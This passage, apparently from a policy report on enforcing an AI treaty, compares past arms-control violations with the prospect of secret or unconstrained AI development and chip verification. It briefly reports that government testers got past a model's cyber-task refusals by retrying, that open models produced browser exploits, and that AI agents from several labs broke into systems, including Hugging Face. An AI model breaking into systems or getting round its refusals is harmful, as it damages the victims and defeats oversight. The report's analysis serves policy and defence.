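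The Soviet Union cheated partly because it thought, or found it convenient to think, that the United States was cheating. President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 and let journalists watch the destruction of the weapons. The Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons laboratory in 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans had continued their programme. American intelligence also spread disinformation that the United States had a secret programme, which may have reinforced the Soviet belief, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. With no inspectors, the United States had no good way to prove that it had stopped. Inspections might not have settled the matter, though, since Zilinskas thinks the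 heads of Soviet intelligence knew the truth and did not necessarily pass it on.

It is hard to see what the Soviet Union gained by breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. It could not deter anyone with weapons it denied having, and it never used them in a major war. The United States did not restart its own programme when it learned of the breach. Nearly every country now belongs to the convention, but it still has no inspectors, and outsiders still do not know what goes on in the Russian institutes.

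### Nuclear weapons: the forecast of 25 and the actual nine

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters he feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Five of them had tested a bomb before 1967, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes them as nuclear powers. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea is the only country to have joined it without nuclear weapons and later built them.

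The treaty does not fully explain why so few countries built nuclear weapons. American protection made a bomb less necessary for Japan and West Germany, and American pressure stopped secret weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan. Kennedy was also describing what might happen if nobody acted, and he may have overestimated how many governments wanted a bomb. Still, one violator did not set off a rush to build nuclear weapons. South Korea and Japan could both build them fairly quickly, but neither has done so in the 20 years since North Korea's first test.

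North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, within months of the first inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took samples indicating that the country had produced more plutonium than it declared. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors in 1994, left the treaty in January 2003 after that deal collapsed, and tested a bomb in October 2006. In the 14 years between the first warning and the test, other governments tried talks, fuel deliveries and sanctions. The United States considered bombing the reactor site in 1994 but held back, partly because North Korea could have shelled Seoul.

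Iraq hid its programme for longer. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started enriching uranium in secret, partly at a complex that IAEA inspectors visited regularly to check other material. The inspectors learned the scale of the work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, and then dismantled the programme. The IAEA's members responded by drawing up stronger inspection rules, which each country can choose to accept. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, claiming that it had revived its weapons programmes, and found that it had not. A false alarm can therefore do more harm than many real violations.

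Libya bought centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, two months after Western officials intercepted a shipment of parts. In 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have since cited his fate as a reason to keep their own nuclear weapons.

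In 2002 an exile group revealed a secret Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz, and the IAEA later found that Iran had concealed enrichment work for 18 years. A 2015 agreement put the programme under strict limits and close inspection, but President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent considered weapons grade. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms at that level just before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 (Gulf News, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*). With further enrichment, that might be enough for ten bombs.

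Inspectors have not been able to verify Iran's stockpile since. Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026. In November, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran disclosed shortly before the first strikes. Gulf News reports that there is no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in monitoring to move towards a bomb. The strikes destroyed much of the programme but also left outsiders with little knowledge of what remains.

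### Chemical weapons: inspectors, and a power nobody has used

Unlike the ban on germ weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*, the convention had 193 members in December 2025, and by 2023 they had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. The Arms Control Association's *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever* puts the total at more than 72,000 tonnes.

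Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* recounts that Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Other countries destroyed the chemicals it shipped abroad, but Bashar al-Assad's government had kept some back. It used sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and a chlorine attack followed in Douma in 2018. Flatoff (2026) writes in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that the United States responded to both attacks with airstrikes. In 2021 the convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia, Assad's ally, still disputes the findings against him.

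The OPCW had doubted Syria's chemical weapons declaration since 2014, but its inspectors did not find the hidden munitions until May 2026, after Assad had fallen. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets with the new government's help. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the inspectors had information about more than 100 others. Of the 26 problems they had found in the declaration since 2014, 19 were still unresolved. Even a cooperative government can lose track of such items, as when 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before anyone could account for them. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he does not expect the declaration ever to be fully accurate.

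The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a stronger power than the ones inspectors used in Syria. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at short notice, and the accused country has no right to refuse. No member had requested one by July 2025 (OPCW, *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025), although Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argued for using one against Assad. The inspectorate cannot start an investigation by itself (OPCW, 2025). A government that requests an inspection risks sending inspectors to the wrong building, which would let the accused country claim innocence, and it may face a retaliatory demand. OPCW members preferred special missions with narrower tasks, which identified the perpetrators of seven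 attacks in Syria but could not stop the attacks.

The ban has survived in the sense that governments accused of using chemical weapons deny doing so rather than defend it. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that Syria got its voting rights back in July 2026. In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs. Allegations from Sudan and Ukraine suggest that Syria was not the last violator.

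### CFC-11: a breach that scientists measured in the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. One of them, CFC-11, was once common in insulating foam, and countries had reported almost no new production since 2006. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that its concentration in the atmosphere was falling much more slowly than expected. They calculated that worldwide emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, after 2012. Old foam and refrigerators legally leak CFC-11 for decades, but these leaks could not easily explain an increase, so someone was probably making it again.

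In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, and models of how winds carry the gas, they estimated that the region emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had visited Chinese foam makers, who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well.

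The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers. Worldwide annual emissions of CFC-11 fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008–2012. Montzka later estimated that the violators had left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 in foam and other products. It will leak out over the coming decades, but the damage to the ozone layer should be small if the illegal production does not resume.

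China was a party to the treaty, and its government had no interest in protecting a few foam makers once other countries knew about them. A state that wanted the CFC-11 for itself would have been much harder to stop.

### He Jiankui: one scientist against a near-universal ban

No worldwide treaty forbids making babies from gene-edited embryos, but most countries with rules on the subject prohibit it. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited it and found none that explicitly allowed it. China's official guidelines ruled it out in 2003.

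The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui edited embryos anyway, altering a gene called CCR5 to try to make the children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none raised the alarm publicly. The journalist Antonio Regalado revealed the project in November 2018, weeks after the twins' birth, with the help of documents in a public register of clinical trials.

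In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000 at the time. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China then wrote the offence explicitly into its criminal code. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to do something similar, but the Russian health ministry called it premature. By the end of 2025 no other laboratory had reported a birth from an edited embryo, although start-ups in the United States had begun raising money for research toward one.

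Many fertility clinics could obtain the equipment He Jiankui used to edit embryos, so scarce equipment cannot explain why so few people copied him. A doctor who did it would risk prison and the end of their career for a medical benefit that couples can usually get more safely in other ways. An AI developer who expected a fortune or a strategic advantage would be much more tempted to break the rules.

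### Why the rules survived

| Violator | Hidden for about | How others found out | Lasting gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 17 years | A defector | None known |
| North Korea | 3 years | Plutonium samples | A nuclear deterrent |
| Iraq | 10 years | Inspections after a lost war | None |
| Libya | 20 years | Intelligence on its suppliers | None |
| Iran | 18 years | An exile group, then inspectors | Highly enriched uranium, whereabouts unverified |
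| Syria | 12 years | A change of government | Use in war until Assad fell |
| Chinese foam makers | 6 years | Measurements of the air | A few years of cheaper foam |
| He Jiankui | Under a year | A journalist | None |

The times are approximate and run from the start of the hidden activity until outsiders had solid evidence of it. Traces in the environment helped only where somebody was collecting them. CFC-11 spreads around the world, and researchers were already measuring it for other reasons. Enrichment and plutonium production leave particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth if they can get into the building. A germ weapons laboratory may look much like a vaccine plant, and it took someone who had worked in a weapons laboratory to expose the Soviet programme.

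None of these violations was catastrophic for the world, though the chemical attacks on Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun were catastrophic for the people there. The extra CFC-11 added to total emissions that everyone else had already cut. Other nuclear powers could deter North Korea, so its neighbours could tolerate its having a bomb. The Soviet programme comes closest to a weakest-link problem, because it worked on smallpox, and an escaped strain engineered to defeat vaccines might have spread everywhere. The world got through those two decades partly by luck, since the agent that did escape was anthrax, which does not pass readily from person to person.

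Several violations also failed to benefit the violators. North Korea is the main exception, since its government has outlasted those of Gaddafi, whom foreign forces helped to overthrow, and Saddam Hussein, whose country was invaded. Neither had nuclear weapons at the time.

These five rules all survived violations, but other agreements did not. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and in 2019 it left the treaty. The treaty had essentially two sides, so a serious breach by one gave the other little reason to stay. A treaty between the United States and China on AI might be just as fragile.

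### Does the nuclear precedent apply to AI?

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in 2023 that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Stubb has more recently favored such an agency. In 2019, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued from nuclear history that the spread of a militarily attractive technology is not inevitable, and that norms and small communities of experts can help contain it.

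In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checking an AI treaty could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have handled before. His argument depends on large training runs continuing to need thousands of specialized chips. These chips may be even easier to control than nuclear technology. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Khan's network could get centrifuge parts made in ordinary workshops in several countries, but no such workshop can make an advanced chip. China is trying to build its own supply chain, though, and if it succeeds, a coalition that excluded it would lose much of this advantage.

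In *Proving the Negative*, the computer scientist Mark Daley (2026) says he thinks the nuclear precedent is useful for designing inspections but a poor guide to whether governments will want them. He calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it, so neither expected to win by cheating a little. If the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI could keep a permanent monopoly, the leading country would have no comparable reason to accept limits. The two camps disagree mainly about whether such a monopoly could last, and nuclear history cannot settle the question because no violator has ever gained that kind of lead. The nuclear record is more reassuring to someone who expects rivals to catch up with any AI within a year or two.

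Daley also compares AI with other weapons by how easily outsiders can recognize them. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use, whereas a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germs for weapons. A cluster of AI chips falls in between, since it is large and uses a lot of power but may serve a chatbot company and an army at once. He adds that the difficulty of recognizing germ weapons production only partly explains why the treaty banning these weapons has no inspectors. Negotiators also quarrelled over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

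A trained AI is easier to copy than a nuclear bomb. A country that has built one bomb needs more enriched uranium or plutonium to build a second, and so does a thief who steals the design. The weights of a trained AI fit on a few storage devices, and anyone with a copy needs only enough chips to run it. A dangerous model is therefore more like a germ than a bomb, because anyone with a small sample can grow more. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run after the developer has copied the model, they have what Daley calls "information, not a warning".

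The delays in the table would be disastrous under such conditions, since a large cluster can finish a training run the size of GPT-4's within weeks and even the foam makers went undetected for six years. But inspectors would have more time than the training run alone, because a violator must first obtain the chips, find a building and connect it to a power supply, which takes far longer than the training. Inspections are better judged by whether others notice the violation before the violator finishes. By that standard the inspectors in North Korea did well, because they found the discrepancy 14 years before the first nuclear test.

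The different AI rules also have different precedents. People who strip the safeguards from downloaded models are more like the foam makers, because there may be many of them and each usually adds a little to the total harm, but they release nothing into the air for scientists to measure. A limit on large training runs is more like the limits on enrichment. None of these cases is a precedent for a superintelligence that nobody can control or recall. They show that a rule can still be useful after somebody breaks it, but the rest of the world could survive every one of these violations.

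North Korea's neighbours and the United States also let it finish building a bomb, despite the long warning, because a war seemed worse to them. Governments convinced that a forbidden AI could kill everyone would have more reason to take risks to stop it. But they would have to be convinced before the AI was finished, by evidence much less familiar than a plutonium sample.

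## Who could build an unconstrained AI?

Someone who wants an unconstrained AI can train a model from scratch, alter an open-weight model, steal the weights of a closed one, or train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). A government that wants a nuclear bomb has fewer options, because hardly anyone will sell it enriched uranium or plutonium and it has to produce the material itself.

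### What a leading model costs to train

The leading American companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, so outsiders have to estimate it. The figures below come from Epoch AI. The last column is Epoch's capability index, which combines results from many standard tests for AI models.

| Model | Developer and release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
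| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

If H100s run at 40 percent of their peak speed, training Grok 4 would have taken 100,000 of them almost five months. Training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, would have taken 1,000 of them about five and a half months. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5's performance with perhaps a tenth of the compute, but it still used almost six times as much as MIRI's draft treaty would allow. Epoch calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

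The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Runs below the frontier are much cheaper. Kimi K2.5's would have cost between about $7 million and $33 million at the rental prices and chip efficiency that *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes for Chinese developers.

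A violator who budgeted only for the final training run would probably fail, because developers use most of their research compute to find out what to train. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only a tenth of it went into the final runs of released models. Over about a year, the Chinese company MiniMax spent $141 million, with 23 percent going to final runs, and Z.ai, also Chinese, spent $216 million, with 12 percent going to final runs. A follower could in theory skip many of the experiments by learning from the leaders. MiniMax's larger share fits that idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

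Staying at the frontier costs far more. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, although that presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

### The United States, China and their companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other American companies can train frontier models today. The US government could fund, direct or take over such a project, and China's government could do the same with Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba. If the rules outlawed the work, most companies would probably stop. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher (2026) describes established developers as generally law-abiding and guesses that worldwide effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it doesn't account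 for a government secretly ordering a company to continue.

China's main handicap is a shortage of chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His engineers partly made up for the shortage with better methods. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, against 30.8 million for a Llama model from Meta that performed no better, though some people doubt DeepSeek's number. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told a commission of the US Congress that Chinese companies have also smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. He estimated that Chinese models were about half a year behind American ones.

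China's lag behind American AI varies by skill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented this as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. But The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models in offensive cyber skills, so Amodei's estimate held up better than the benchmarks suggested.

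Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, helps developers who are behind catch up, but only up to a point. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of doing this with their models, and Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that it might let a developer match a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Distillation cannot fit all of a large model's knowledge into a much smaller one, and nobody can distil a model that its owner keeps private. Ho admits the evidence is patchy. He also thinks the savings can be much larger for a developer who wants one narrow skill, which could be a dangerous one such as breaking into computers.

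A violator could steal a trained model instead of paying to train one. Lohn argues that China now has more reason to do so, partly because Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public, so a rival has to steal it to learn what it can do. Insiders could also leak a model. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. But a violator who steals a model may not know how to build the next one.

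China also blocks American AI services and has discouraged purchases of American chips even when Washington allowed them, because it fears depending on a supplier that could cut it off. Lohn thinks Chinese developers are competing to get cheap models used everywhere, while American developers are competing to build the most capable system. If he is right, China can race for superintelligence but has so far shown less interest in it than the United States has.

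### Other states

Several other governments could exceed a low limit on training. In 2023 a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times MIRI's ceiling. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed one company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Even if each GB300 were no faster than an H100, 35,000 of them could repeat Kimi K2.5's final run in about five days. But the US government sets conditions on these countries' access to chips, and they would find it hard to replace the chips after a breach.

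A poorer state would be more likely to steal a model. North Korea has few advanced chips, but its hackers are among the world's most successful at stealing. The FBI blamed them for taking about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Running one copy of a large model takes a few servers at most, so a country that could never train a frontier model might still run one. Using it for research or large-scale hacking would take many more chips.

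### What anyone can download

Small groups depend on what larger organisations publish. In 2023 a seller offered criminals a chatbot called WormGPT, reportedly made from a free model. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), they have lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025.

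Two groups have separately measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*. In October, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight models*, using the newer GLM-5.3. The gap may have widened because two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April. AISI had warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would match those jumps.

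Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, but they may hardly need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again. A long simulated attack on a corporate network cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's, which did not get as far. Epoch later found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, on people who had not yet received the updates.

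Defenders use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says a system that can stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics within a week.

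Running a published model is much easier than training a new one. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the cost of training the latest open-weight models at over $100 million in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The largest attempt so far to train a model by linking scattered computers instead of using a data centre has reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used dedicated AI chips at several sites. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world.

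### Why more actors become capable each year

Estimates of how fast better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table applies these rates to Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5's training compute and gives the time until someone could train an equally good model within MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a model like GPT-5 fits under the limit |
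|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.8 years |
| 6 times | 2.3 years |
| 16 times | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 1 year |

The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. Ho and colleagues got about threefold in 2024. They studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, in models released from 2012 to 2023. Later work by Ho and others compared models across many benchmarks and found about sixfold. Scher got 16 to 60 times in a December 2025 post that he called a quick analysis. He included later stages of training and followed the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Some of those models may have learned from the answers of stronger ones, which would have helped their developers catch up. A violator cut off from the newest models would get less of that help, though it could still learn from models that are already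 public.

Algorithmic progress may also help a developer with 1,000 chips much less than one with 100,000. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both changes save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so the measured rate of progress depends on which model one starts from.

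*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes an extreme version of this, in which new algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to use them. If compute stops growing, capability eventually stops growing too, however good the algorithms become. That would make limits on chips more effective. But the paper also notes that developers may have found ideas best suited to large scale because they kept building larger systems. If a treaty made large runs impossible, researchers might look harder for ideas that work on small ones.

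Companies can also slow followers down by keeping their best methods secret, but *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that followers still catch up in the long run as long as the progress everyone shares does not fall to zero.

### How much compute does a discovery need?

A limit on chips would not stop all useful research on algorithms, because some of it takes little computing. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) calculated the computing that inventors reported using for each of 36 innovations found in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap of 8 H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap on total operations at the amount used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. The inventors of the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for all the experiments in their paper, which one H100 could now repeat in a little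 over a day.

Scher cites this result as a reason not to rely on chip limits alone. Researchers at MIRI, where he and Barnett both work, also compared it with their own proposed threshold of 16 H100s. About two thirds of the innovations needed less computing capacity than that, so the threshold alone would have prevented only about a third. For this reason, the draft treaty also restricts research.

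But Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of showing that an idea holds up in a large model. Scher reports, from an interview with the Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, that many ideas work in small experiments and then disappoint at scale. OpenAI spends billions of dollars on research compute, which it would hardly do if eight chips were enough. Among innovations that took significant compute, the number of operations used also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take the capacity of about 1,000 H100s.

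A small group with a few chips could therefore discover something important, but it would struggle to confirm the discovery. It might publish the idea or pass it to someone with a larger cluster. An ideologically motivated academic who posts a method online may contribute more to a violation than a group that tries to do everything itself.

### Aum Shinrikyo: a rich sect that wanted mass killing

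The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of a religious group with money, scientists and a wish to kill many people. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming. By the mid-1990s the sect claimed about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia. It took members' savings and ran businesses, including a chain of computer shops. Estimates of its assets went as high as $1 billion, several times what Z.ai spent on research compute in a year.

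Aum's biological weapons failed. Its members tried to spread botulinum toxin from 1990 and sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building in 1993, but nobody is known to have died. Geneticists later showed that the anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines. The sect's chemical weapons were more effective. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands.

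Aum had planned to make sarin by the tonne. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for a 2011 study for the Center for a New American Security. They concluded that the sect had enough money but lacked practical skill, especially in biology, where following written instructions is not enough. Asahara gave important jobs to loyal followers rather than to the best scientists available, and secrecy kept him from hiring outside experts. The police did little to stop him for years, partly because they were reluctant to investigate a registered religion. But after a newspaper reported in January 1995 that investigators had found traces of sarin near the sect's compound, Aum destroyed most of its stock, and it later made the batch for the subway attack in a hurry.

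A sect like Aum would have much the same difficulty training a frontier model today, since that also takes experience that few people have. But it could download an open-weight model and use it without knowing how to train one, whereas Aum could not download a finished weapon. The model may also explain the practical steps that Aum's biologists got wrong. Aum shows that a wealthy group may sincerely want a catastrophe, and its failures are less reassuring if such a group only has to use what others have built.

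### Could a drug cartel build a superintelligence?

After MIRI researchers published their draft treaty, a reader raised the harder case of Latin American drug cartels, which are rich, interested in unusual weapons and difficult to defeat. The reader argued that if everyone else stopped developing superintelligence, a cartel might see it as a chance to gain a decisive advantage. The cartel could get chips that no longer had a legal use, and a surprising number of AI researchers would defect to it once their work was illegal.

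One of MIRI's researchers called this a "non-trivial problem" and an interesting case study, but disputed two of its assumptions. The researcher argued that chips would not sit unused, because the treaty would let owners keep running today's models under monitoring, so chips would still have a strong legal market. The researcher also argued that few people know how to advance frontier AI. Some of them might defect, but their colleagues and friends would press them not to, and governments would intervene as they do against terrorist recruitment. Treaty members would also crack down on smuggling, as they do for materials that could be used in nuclear weapons.

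Cartels can acquire technology, as the reader says. Mexico's Zetas built a private radio network across much of the country, and the authorities suspected them of kidnapping technicians to run it. A large cartel earns billions of dollars a year and could afford a budget like Z.ai's. A thousand H100s would cost about $40 million at Alexander's price of about $40,000 each, excluding servers and the building.

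Copying last year's model, however, is much easier than building a superintelligence. The world's best-funded companies have not built one, even with tens of billions of dollars and thousands of specialists. MIRI's researchers guess that if the 500 most important people stopped work, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its present pace. A cartel would have to recruit a good share of those people and keep them productive in hiding. It also needs little more than hired gunmen and bribes to protect its business, and a leader who understood the risk of losing control of a superintelligence might choose not to build one.

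The MIRI researcher's answer depends on human experts remaining scarce. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect. A cartel that obtained such a system could use it to do research, running as many copies as its chips allowed. The reader's scenario is therefore implausible with today's technology but becomes more likely the longer governments wait to agree on rules, unless they prevent models capable of AI research from circulating.

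### Three kinds of unconstrained AI, three sets of builders

If "unconstrained" means lacking safeguards, almost anyone with some technical skill, including criminals and sects, can get such an AI today by altering a published model. No treaty can prevent this for models already published. But only a dozen or so developers, mostly Chinese, produce open-weight models near the frontier, so a rule that bound them could stop small groups from getting more capable models.

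If "unconstrained" means exceeding a permitted capability, the number of possible violators depends on where the limit lies. By June 2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, so many developers could break MIRI's limit right away. Fewer than ten companies, all in the United States or China, can train a model that competes with today's best. Nobody has yet shown that they can build a superintelligence. For this kind of violation, the US and Chinese governments and their companies are the main concern for now, and other states could join them within a few years if algorithms keep improving and chips stay on sale. A criminal group or sect would need a stolen model or someone else's breakthrough.

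If "unconstrained" means out of anyone's control, the most likely source is an organisation that already has very capable systems, as the break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta suggest. Anyone who stole such a model would add to the danger by running it without the developer's monitoring or knowledge of how it misbehaves. Altered open-weight models can also escape control, but they are months behind the best models, which defenders can use against them if they have access and act in time.

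## Could a secret AI project be found?

Detection matters for violators who hide their work, above all a government or company that accepts the rules and breaks them in secret. If an outsider trains a forbidden AI openly, no search is needed. Several violators of earlier treaties stayed hidden for ten years or more, but a large cluster can finish a training run in weeks, so other governments would need to notice the chips, the building or the people before the run ends.

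*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, lists many claims governments might want to check, including claims about the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied, the uses of the finished model, and the size and speed of the computers. Any of these is much easier to check if inspectors know where the computers are.

### Three tasks

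Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects that few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, divides policing them into three tasks. Inspectors have to stop owners from misusing chips that are already under watch, keep new chips from leaving the watched system, and find chips that are already hidden.

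Monitored chips are the easiest to manage. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that every chip would sit in a facility where inspectors have regular access and where cameras, power meters and reruns of declared work show what the chips are doing. If doubts remain, the authorities can cut the power to the whole site. Lowering the limit on training makes monitoring more expensive, because more sites need watching, but not impossible.

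The supply of new AI chips depends on a few companies. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory to the data centre. If they could not track a factory's output, governments could halt production there.

Finding hidden chips fails first. For the other two tasks, inspectors start with chips or factories they know about, but here they must search for sites that nobody has confirmed exist. Small sites leave fewer traces than large ones and resemble many more ordinary buildings. As better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, the sites that matter shrink until inspectors can no longer pick them out. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that secret chip factories could eventually become feasible too, but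 these would still be larger and easier to spot than the data centres inspectors would be looking for by then.

If countries track new chips successfully, they only have to search for hidden ones once, when the agreement begins. Chips sold before that date make the search harder, which is a reason to start keeping records before there is a treaty.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility. They do not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was policing its own companies honestly, and they leave out gaming cards and other consumer chips.

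### How small can a hidden site be?

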